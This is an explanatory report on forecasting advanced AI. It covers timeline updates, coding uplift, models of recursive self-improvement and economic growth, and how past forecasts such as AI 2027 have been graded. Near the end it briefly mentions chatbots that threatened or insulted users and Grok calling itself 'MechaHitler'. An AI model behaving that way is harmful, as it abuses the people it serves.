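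Three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved both forecasts earlier again, to mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland. New systems had continued the fast trend in METR's measurements, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo, and he reduced his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one.

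These changes cut the time to reach the required horizon from 58 months to 36, if AI starts with an 80% horizon of 4 hours and a year of work is 2,000 hours. The first figure assumes a three-year requirement and a doubling every 5.5 months, and the second assumes a one-year requirement and a doubling every 4 months. METR's data supported the faster doubling, but the lower requirement was based on Kokotajlo's impression of one product.

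### Uplift and revenue

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project said that time horizons had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knew what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, so the project added two other ways to set the requirement for an automated coder.

One uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the forecasters extrapolate uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2× at the time, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to 20×. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings. Changing one of his inputs at a time gives these dates:

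| Assumption | Months from August 2026 | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's estimates | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift is already 4× | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift is only 1.2× | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift minus 1 doubles every 3.6 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| An automated coder requires 32× | 25 | September 2028 |

The predicted date depends most on today's uplift, which companies could in principle measure. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04× and 1.2×, but METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. The average answer in an April 2026 Anthropic survey was 4×. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2× reflects his judgment about how to weigh such evidence.

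There is even less evidence for the doubling time. The uplift reported in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25× to 4× in seven months, so uplift minus 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. But the earlier figure was the median for 30 heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the later one was a geometric mean. The forecasters also thought the newer system, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually good for its date, and correcting for this gave a doubling time of about three and a half months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to researchers who thought the doubling was slower.

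The other addition uses the revenue of the leading AI company, which is the easiest of these quantities to measure. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests of AI. But forecasters must still guess how much a company with an automated coder would earn, and revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing power the company devotes to serving customers.

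All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. This agreement deserves less weight than he gave it. The same few people chose the inputs to all three methods. They mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing, but acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views. The methods also share many assumptions about how fast effective compute will grow, so if those are wrong, all three dates will be too.

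### The forecasts of November 2026

Less than three months later, the forecasters decided they had been too slow. METR had sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

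METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Progress 1.9 times as fast is an increase of 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

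All of them now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than do without it. In August, Kokotajlo had given this a 50% chance before 2029, and he was the most bullish of them. They also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. They compared several ways of estimating the date for the researcher:

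| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste (its skill at choosing what to try) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
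| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model with a 1.7× speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The earliest date deserves the most suspicion. In Kokotajlo's version, fewer than 4% of runs reach a 1.7× speedup by November. Those runs combine several inputs that favor fast progress, so they unsurprisingly continue quickly. Lifland and colleagues found that the date moves later if the runs must also show a 1.2× speedup in May. They offered possible reasons for their model's failure but reached no firm conclusion. Because the model nearly ruled out the present situation, its forecasts are shaky even without the runs that were wrong.

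In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi agrees that forecasts should have shifted to earlier dates. He thinks forecasters should have made many of these changes months sooner, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing how fast they were moving. But he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and he worries that some people are overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a possibility.

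### Measurements and judgments

Every one of these forecasts combines something that somebody measured with something that a forecaster had to judge.

| Trend | Measured or reported | Judged |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Price of chips, training budgets, gains from algorithms | How much computation transformative AI needs |
| Time horizon | Successes on METR's tasks | What horizon is enough, and whether doublings will get shorter |
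| Coding uplift | Surveys and a METR study | Today's uplift, its doubling time and the uplift that is enough |
| Revenue | Company revenue | What revenue is enough, and how soon growth will slow |
| Progress at Anthropic | Growth in scores on the company's index | How much of the acceleration AI caused |

The judgments in the last column are hard to replace with measurements because most of them concern systems that don't exist yet. Sarma and colleagues want independent researchers to stress-test such models, as economists do with growth forecasts. Outsiders could test METR's horizons by hiring more people to do the tasks, or test uplift estimates by randomly deciding which programmers may use AI.

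Anthropic's acceleration has already happened, so there is evidence about its cause. Anthropic's employees reported that its best internal system made them about 12 times as productive, while overall progress only doubled. Both could be true if experiments or computing power limit progress, but employees may also overestimate how much AI helps. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, found that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, but that does not rule out higher spending on staff and experiments.

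This dispute greatly affects the forecasts. If AI caused 30% of the acceleration instead of 80%, it would have sped up progress by about 1.3× instead of 1.7×, and there would be much less acceleration for the August model to explain. Outsiders can't settle the question for now, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's report. According to Mother Jones, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the evidence was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their research.

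## Models of research feedback and economic growth

Even if AI has already made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, progress won't necessarily keep speeding up. Better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, but researchers use up the easiest improvements first. Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion left open which effect is stronger. Researchers now compare the two effects in AI using a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995.

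### When progress speeds itself up

Let A be software efficiency, meaning how much an AI company gets out of a given amount of computation. If a new training method reaches the same test scores with half the computation, A has doubled. The model says that

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

where R is research input, such as the number of researchers, and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra research helps. It is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.4, ten times as many researchers make progress only 2.5 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts its growth rate by 29% unless research input increases.

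While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies hire them. Now suppose that AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R doubles too. R is then proportional to A, which gives

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises. Researchers usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β), which makes the time to the next doubling easy to calculate.

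| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.35, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| r | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.93 | 1.11 |
| Time for ten doublings if the first takes a year | 7.5 years | 16.7 years |

In the first case, infinitely many doublings would take about 15 years. Real software would reach some limit before then, but the explosion would be slow even without one. r determines whether progress accelerates, but the acceleration could take months or decades depending on the starting speed. If the first doubling took a month instead of a year, an r of 1.2 would give ten doublings in seven and a half months.

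In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden therefore combine r with three other quantities: how much progress speeds up when AI first takes over the research, how far software is from its limits, and how much AI researchers get in one another's way when they work in parallel. They guess that such an explosion has about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten.

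### Estimating r

λ and β are hard to measure separately, but researchers can estimate their ratio, r, from history. If software efficiency, A, has grown at a steady rate while research input also grew, the extra input must have just offset the rising difficulty, so r is the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research input. For example, r is 1 if both triple every year, and 0.5 if A triples while research input grows ninefold, because research input then doubles twice for every doubling of A.

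Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put r at about 1. They use an estimate that software efficiency triples every year, and assume that research input triples too, because staff at the leading companies and the world's stock of AI chips have both grown at about that rate. But they list other estimates of software progress, which would give quite different values of r.

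| Yearly growth in software efficiency | r if research input triples | r if research input grows fivefold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5× (initial training of the largest models) | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| 3× (initial training) | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 3.5× (all stages of development) | 1.14 | 0.78 |
| 10× (all stages, a newer estimate) | 2.10 | 1.43 |

The last column matters because AI now contributes to research input. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Outsiders don't know how large that share is, and if it is still small, total research input may not have grown much faster than before.

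Studies of other kinds of software, such as computer vision and chess programs, found an r of about 1.25, according to *GATE* (2025), a paper by Epoch AI. Davidson had estimated about 5.2 for computer chips. Extra research therefore seems to yield much more progress in chips than in software, but new chips must be manufactured before anyone can use them.

The estimates for software fall on both sides of 1, so they don't show whether its progress would accelerate without more chips or people. They are also based on research done by humans. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert argues that adding AI agents to a problem produces more and more repetition and waste, which would mean a lower λ in the model. He still expects AI to change society enormously within a few years, but thinks the trend will be closer to linear than exponential.

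### Bottlenecks

The basic equation treats research input as a single quantity, but AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs, and most of the rest went to experiments.

Economists describe how two inputs work together with a constant-elasticity production function. With equal weights, it is

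R = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where L is research labor, E is computing power for experiments, and ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is 1, they are interchangeable. If ρ is below zero, research needs both.

Suppose ρ is −1 and both inputs start at 1, so R is also 1. Ten times as much labor raises R to 1.82, and unlimited labor raises it only to 2. A company with millions of AI researchers and a fixed stock of chips could therefore at most double its research input. This limit depends heavily on ρ. Unlimited labor would multiply research input by at most 1.15 if ρ is −5, by 4 if it is −0.5, and by 32 if it is −0.2.

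A bottleneck can stop acceleration long before the limit. When ρ is −1 and labor has grown tenfold, a further 1% increase in labor raises research input by only 0.09%. Progress would then accelerate only if r were above 11, far higher than any estimate for software.

In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) reply that better algorithms have also made experiments and training runs more efficient. If doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many useful experiments, E grows along with L and the bottleneck disappears. This reply works if researchers can keep learning from experiments of the same size. If they have to test each idea on a system nearly as large as the one they want to build, they will need more chips.

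Cunningham and colleagues accept findings that offer some evidence that past software improvements helped large training runs much more than small ones. In their extreme example, a system's capability equals T multiplied by A or T, whichever is smaller, where T is the computing power used in training and A is the quality of the software. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until T also rises.

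Nobody has a good estimate of ρ for AI research. One study tried to infer it from how companies responded to changes in the relative prices of labor and computing power, but the results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues propose an experiment in which companies randomly give some teams more researchers or more computing power. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. A manager who answers 10%, 70% and 100%, respectively, thinks her team is mainly short of computing power.

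Bottlenecks can also arise within software itself. Suppose a company's training consists of two processes, each using half the computation, and AI makes one of them a thousand times as efficient. Training becomes only about twice as efficient, because the other process still uses as much computation as before. While the first process was improving, the company's progress might have looked like the start of an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making existing models run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model.

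Feedback also takes time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds the delay between an improvement in AI and the resulting increase in research productivity. A company that takes six months to train a model and put it to work on research can complete only two cycles a year, however much each model helps with the next.

### Davidson's takeoff model and GATE

The equation for r assumes that AI already does all the research. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Davidson modeled the transition, when AI can do some tasks but not others. His model is based on effective compute, which combines computing power with software efficiency. The user specifies how much effective compute AI needs to do every task, and the smaller amount it needs to start having a large effect on the economy. Davidson calls the distance between these two amounts the FLOP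 gap, after the floating-point operations that computers perform.

The length of takeoff depends largely on how much more effective compute AI needs to do everything than to start transforming the economy. If it needs 10,000 times as much, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, takeoff lasts four years. If it needs 100 times as much, takeoff lasts two. Feedback shortens takeoff in both cases, because AI takes over more of the research on chips and software, and investors spend more as AI becomes more useful.

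Epoch AI's GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model) builds the same idea into a model of the world economy. Each year the economy invests in chips and in hardware and software research. These investments raise effective compute, which determines what share of tasks AI can do and how many "digital workers" are available to do them. People, AI and ordinary capital such as buildings then produce the year's output, part of which is reinvested in AI. The model assumes that a single planner makes all the investment decisions to maximize the long-run benefit from consumption. Users can change dozens of settings and see the effects on economic growth, investment, automation and the size of the largest training run.

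By default, GATE assumes that AI can do every task once effective training compute reaches about 10^36.5 operations. AI starts to take over new tasks at around 10^30.5, and each tenfold increase from there adds another 15% of all tasks. The higher threshold comes from Cotra's biological anchors, so it has the same weaknesses. Users can set it anywhere from 10^33 to 10^41, a 100-million-fold range.

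In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025), two of GATE's developers, report that the world economy could grow by more than 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year requires automating 50–70% of tasks. These results surprised them because they expected the tasks that still need people to hold back the rest of the economy.

The constant-elasticity function helps explain the result. GATE's default ρ for tasks in the economy is −0.65. If unlimited AI labor does 30% of tasks and the number of people doing each remaining task stays the same, the total output of labor rises by 73%. At 70% automation it rises more than sixfold, and at 90% more than 34-fold. A 73% increase is modest compared with unlimited growth, but it would be extremely fast if it happened within a few years.

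### What GATE leaves out

GATE's planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, nearly a quarter of world output. By comparison, OpenAI's Stargate project was a $500 billion commitment. The planner spends so much because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that did all their work would capture much of that value. Potlogea and Ho think this is some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. But they acknowledge that investors may see something important that the model lacks, and they could not fully explain the difference between the model's investment and actual investment.

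Epoch AI considers its model's default prediction of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. To get more moderate results, it added three optional obstacles: companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors don't know how much AI will be able to automate, and workers can't move to other tasks. With all three, the simulated economy still grows by 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks.

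In Potlogea and Ho's simulation, investors think there is a 50% chance that AI will never be able to do more than 30% of tasks. This limit never occurs, because *GATE* still assumes that enough effective compute eventually automates everything. The results therefore show how doubt delays full automation, but not how the economy would grow if AI could never do certain tasks.

GATE also leaves out robots, shortages of data and competition between companies. Some of its omissions lower its growth estimates instead, because AI in the model doesn't improve any technology outside computing. It never discovers a better battery or a cheaper way to build houses, for example. Epoch AI advises against reading the results as precise predictions, and its documentation describes them as conditional forecasts that do not represent its own views.

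*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes research in other sectors in its model. Better software can help researchers design better chips, which help them write better software, while a growing economy pays for more research of every kind. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, fully automating software research and 5% of the research in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. Infinite growth is impossible, so the result means that the model would stop working within six years.

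These feedback loops can accelerate progress together even if each is too weak to do so alone. In one version of the model by Cunningham and colleagues, the strengths of the loops add up, and progress accelerates if the total is above 1. If the strength of the software loop is 0.7, and that of the loop in which AI earns money that buys more chips is 0.4, the total is 1.1. But the second loop is slower because someone has to sell the product, order the chips and build a data center.

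### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues also estimated the feedback from today's AI, which does only part of the research. They asked how much a gain in software efficiency improves AI, how much the better AI adds to research, and how much further progress that research produces.

They measured AI's ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They had already estimated r at about 1, which means research effort must double for the next doubling of software efficiency to come as quickly as the last. To keep up that pace on its own, a 4.5-point gain in AI's ability must therefore double research effort, so each point must add about 15%. If each point added more than that, progress would accelerate even if companies stopped adding people and chips.

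The researchers found almost no direct evidence of how much each point adds, so they made a rough estimate. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had found no clear benefit from AI in software engineering. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is compound growth of 9% per point. At that rate, doubling software efficiency would add only about 48% to research effort.

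They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration, although it seems to be getting stronger. This conclusion is compatible with METR's later finding that Anthropic's progress had sped up, because Anthropic was also adding staff and chips.

The conclusion is sensitive to its inputs. The table below multiplies the three steps, using two values of r from the earlier table and several estimates of how much AI increases research effort. Acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1.

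| Increase in research effort over 16 points | Strength if r is 1 | Strength if r is 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4× | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2× | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4× | 0.56 | 1.18 |

If software efficiency grows tenfold a year and AI quadruples research effort, the feedback is already strong enough. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Even if AI makes researchers four times as productive, labor is only one input to research. If labor accounts for a third of the cost, quadrupling its productivity raises research effort by only about 59%, and the strength of the feedback is 0.19 or 0.39.

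An average over 16 points may also hide a recent change. Suppose AI doubled researchers' productivity over the first 12 points and doubled it again over the last four. The average would still be 9% a point, but each of the last four would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. Two of the researchers call the calibration "very loose" in METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026) and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

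### Evidence from inside the laboratories

Better data on how much AI helps researchers would narrow this range. Cunningham and colleagues collected most of the figures below, and Willison (2026) reproduced OpenAI's chart of spending on coding agents.

| Evidence | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code that each Anthropic engineer merges per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | Up about 8× | More code is not the same as more progress |
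| Anthropic staff's estimates of their own productivity | About 4× | People may overestimate how much AI helps |
| METR's survey of technical workers | 1.4–2× | Also based on people's own estimates |
| Research decisions by Claude Mythos Preview and by human researchers | AI did better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for 2025 models | A project needs more than good individual decisions |
| Daily spending on coding agents by the median OpenAI researcher, February to late August 2026 | From almost nothing to about $600 | Measures use, not benefit |

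Anthropic's engineers merge about eight times as much code as in 2024, but this doesn't mean research is eight times as fast. If a researcher spends half her time coding, even instant coding would only double her output, unless she also did the rest of her work faster.

Spending on coding agents is stronger evidence that they help, because OpenAI could have used the money for something else, but it reveals little about how much they help. If a researcher costs the company $4,000 a day, agents that cost $600 a day break even when they make her 15% more productive. Spending rose fastest in late July, when Willison guesses employees got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra.

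Tests of AI's research skills show why a single uplift figure can mislead. AI generally does better on optimization problems than people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on them, but it often fails at complex debugging. An optimization problem usually has a score that AI can try to improve thousands of times, while debugging may require understanding why a large system isn't working correctly. A company could therefore see large gains in one part of its research and very small ones in another.

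Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how fast their software efficiency grows, how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. These figures would help outsiders estimate r and the strength of the feedback. The most direct evidence would come from randomly giving some research teams a newer model and comparing their progress with that of other teams.

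### Why the economy may change slowly

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even rapid progress in AI will take decades to transform the economy. They distinguish the invention of new AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from adoption by people and organizations. They compare AI to electricity. Factory owners who simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their buildings and the way people worked in them.

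Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. A hospital can't let AI choose treatments just because it did well on a medical exam. The hospital needs evidence that the system works for its own patients, staff who know when to overrule it, and someone who is responsible if it causes harm. A better model next month doesn't shorten that process much, and may require the hospital to repeat some of it.

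The economic evidence so far supports more modest forecasts than those of the GATE model. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, a tiny fraction of what GATE predicts. AI researchers also expect full automation to come long after machines are capable of it. In a large survey cited by Sarma and colleagues, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labor. Some of this 69-year gap may be due to how the questions were worded.

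Advanced AI differs from electricity in two ways that could make its adoption much faster. It could help a hospital plan tests, train staff and write new procedures, whereas an electric motor couldn't help a factory owner redesign his building. Companies also don't need to install new machinery to use a better model. These differences wouldn't shorten long medical trials, though.

The argument for slow diffusion is weakest inside AI companies, which can use their own models long before anyone else. OpenAI's researchers went from spending almost nothing on coding agents to about $600 a day in roughly six months. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which help with the rest of the economy. AI might become far better at improving algorithms while most hospitals, schools and construction sites change little. Governments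 would then get little warning of an intelligence explosion from growth statistics.

Slow adoption could still hold back AI research by limiting the money for chips. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, but outside investors pay for most of their spending, and they might stop if customers took decades to arrive. Local opposition can also limit computing power, and it led developers to cancel at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026. If AI research depends on ever more computing power, these limits would slow it. They would matter much less to a company whose r was well above 1 and whose AI could keep finding better algorithms on the chips it already had.

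## How past scenarios and forecasts have fared

Nobody can check yet whether r is above 1, but the dates given in many older technology forecasts have passed. Forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive have a poor record. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong, who later co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, and Kaj Sotala studied 95 such predictions. More than a third of the predictors expected it in 15 to 25 years, regardless of when they were writing. Experts predicted much the same dates as non-experts.

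Forecasts of particular inventions did better. In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright had a panel judge the list in 2002, and it rated fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, so the label "very likely" was overconfident. But about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications were right, because Kahn and Wiener could extrapolate a steady trend in the price and power of electronics.

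### Predictions and their graders

Holden Karnofsky, who proposed nearcasting, commissioned the research group Arb to grade predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He wanted to know whether long-range predictions are useful. Arb gave a prediction 2 points if it was clearly right, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if it was clearly wrong. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) reports that Asimov's predictions, which looked 36 years ahead on average, had an average score of 0.82. Karnofsky concluded in 2022 that futurists' track record seemed fine.

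Later that year the programmer Dan Luu graded well-known futurists and found most of them wrong far more often than right. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has claimed that 86% of his predictions came true, while Luu put his accuracy at 7%. Luu also thought the grading in Karnofsky's review was too generous.

Honest graders can score the same forecast very differently. Someone in 1970 might have predicted that people would see each other on the telephone by 2000. Video calls existed in 2000, but hardly anyone made them until they became ordinary about fifteen years later. One grader might mark the prediction wrong, another might give half credit because the technology existed, and a third might be impressed that anyone foresaw it. Graders also have to decide which predictions to include, and easy ones such as "computers will get faster" raise the overall score.

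The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the industry, shows how much the scoring of partial hits can change a forecaster's measured accuracy. Its editors have graded 69 of their own predictions from the 2018 to 2025 editions and count 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Their accuracy is 48% if partial hits count as misses, 57% if they count as half a hit (the figure the editors publish) and 67% if they count as full hits. The editors point out that they could score well by predicting that nothing unusual will happen, but they prefer predictions that are "wrong in an informative way".

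To account for easy predictions, Arb also rated difficulty, from 1 for something already generally known to 5 for a prescient claim with no trend behind it. Multiplying correctness by difficulty gives forecasters more credit for being right about something surprising. But difficulty is even more subjective than correctness, because a grader who knows what happened has to remember how surprising it once was.

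### Scoring *What 2026 looks like*

The 2025 evaluation applied Arb's scale to Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 story. The evaluator took 35 predictions from the chapters on 2022 to 2024 and graded them in about an hour, mostly by intuition.

| Year | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
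| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

The evaluation gives an average correctness of 1.43 out of 2, though the counts in the table average 1.34. Both figures are well above Asimov's, but Kokotajlo was forecasting one to three years ahead and Asimov 36. Kokotajlo's accuracy fell steadily over those three years, so comparing their scores is weak evidence of who was the better forecaster.

Some of the correct predictions are impressive for 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Kokotajlo wrote that AI companies' revenue in 2023 would be high enough to recoup training costs within about a year. He also predicted that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5×10^25 operations, and a reader of the evaluation pointed to a model from that year trained with 3×10^25. None of the seven wrong predictions was easy, as each was rated at least 3 for difficulty.

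He wrongly predicted that in 2024 the chip shortage would ease as new factories opened and that enthusiasm for AI would fade. The evaluator found seven factories that had opened since 2022, but only three seemed able to make chips useful for AI, and none could make the most advanced ones.

Kokotajlo reviewed the story himself in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview with Collier (2026). The chapter on 2025 says that making models bigger is no longer fashionable and that developers let them run longer before answering, which is roughly what happened. Assistants that browse the web and use a computer arrived when he expected. He had thought companies would train language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used math, coding and research problems instead. The assistants in the story also play video games with their users. He said he should have done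 some arithmetic on the business side, because processing a game's images is expensive and would bring in little extra revenue.

Several other developments came faster than the story predicted. The United States restricted chip exports in 2022, two years earlier than in the story. He expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly to chatbots by 2026, but says the number is already in the billions.

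Kokotajlo's biggest miss was his prediction that propaganda would split the internet into rival political territories, which has not happened. He concedes that he was probably wrong, but he also told Collier that propaganda's effect might be as large as he had predicted without anyone noticing, or small enough to ignore. Nobody can grade the prediction properly if both are possible. He also admitted that his claims about chip factories were not quantitative enough for anyone to say how wrong they were.

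On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander judged Kokotajlo's story more favorably than the 54% in the table would suggest. He wrote that someone who didn't check the publication date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years since. He was introducing *AI 2027*, which he had helped to write, so he had a reason to admire its predecessor. Still, the two assessments are compatible. A history can have the right outline even if almost half of its individual claims are wrong or doubtful, and Kokotajlo was trying to get the outline right.

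The evaluator also asked a language model, o3-mini, to grade the predictions for 2022 and 2023. On a scale from 0 to 2, its correctness scores differed from the human scores by an average of 0.75. It couldn't search the web, and it once graded a prediction about 2030. Newer models with web access would probably do much better. Cheap, consistent grading would make it possible to compare hundreds of forecasters on one scale, which nobody has done.

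### How the authors graded *AI 2027*

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) compared the first nine months of the AI 2027 scenario with what happened. The graders expressed each quantitative result as a pace multiplier, where 1 means that events are keeping up with the scenario. If the scenario places an event six months after publication and it takes twelve, the multiplier is 0.5.

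| Prediction | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| Growth of computing power | Rapid | Mostly on pace |

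Overall, they estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the story's pace. Different ways of combining the categories gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, and their median is 84%. These figures are higher because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace.

In a simplified example, suppose the seven predictions about computing power each have a multiplier of 1, and the other eight, spread evenly over four categories, each have a multiplier of 0.55. The average over the 15 predictions is 0.76, but the average over the five categories is 0.64. The graders preferred to average over categories because they are fairly confident about how much computing power companies will have, and much less confident about how capable AI will be as a result. This reason is sensible, but the graders also chose the categories,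 and the result would have been higher if they had split computing power into chips, data centers and training runs.

The graders then lengthened the scenario's timeline. *AI 2027* puts the takeoff in 2027, between 21 and 33 months after publication. Dividing those figures by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, which puts the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. The graders also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow before the takeoff, so they moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

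Two of the results show how much a single multiplier can depend on which forecast curve is used for comparison. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the April 2025 timeline model in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. It was growing at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the forecasters had published, which was the one in the faulty graph titotal had criticized. AI therefore appeared slightly ahead of the forecast when compared with the model run, but well behind it when compared with the graph.

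The other difficult case is how much AI speeds up research. Its score was low mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of where AI started. Suppose a forecaster believes in April that AI speeds up research by 20% and predicts 30% by December. In December she estimates 20%, but she now thinks the April figure was really 10%. The speedup grew by the 10 percentage points she predicted, yet it is no higher than her original April estimate. AI was less useful than she thought, but it improved about as fast as she expected.

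Most of the qualitative predictions were on pace. Companies released agents that could shop and book trips, few people used them, and specialized coding agents spread quickly. Some of the predictions were easy, and the graders admit that their description of how companies train models to follow a written specification was already true when it was published. One doubtful prediction was that by late 2025 there would be no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when chatbots threatened or insulted users without encouragement. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The graders couldn't decide whether this counted, because users had provoked some of it.

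### Weeks late or years late

Outsiders read the same evidence differently. *AI 2027* predicted that by about August 2025, AI agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified and 65% on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks. In October, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) noted that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 82% and 62% at the end of September, and concluded that the predictions were late by weeks rather than months.

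A commenter thought this was far too kind, and that something more like "AI 2029" would fit the data. The 82% came from letting the model make many attempts in parallel and choosing among them, which is why it is so far above the 74.5% in the official grading. Even if such scores count, AI had gained 12 points in six months, or 2 a month, which is 33% slower than the 15 points in five months, or 3 a month, that the story required. Scores of this kind had risen by only 1.8 points in the previous four months, and at that rate the 85% would arrive more than 60% late. The OSWorld score was for a revised version of the test, on which some models did better than before and others worse.

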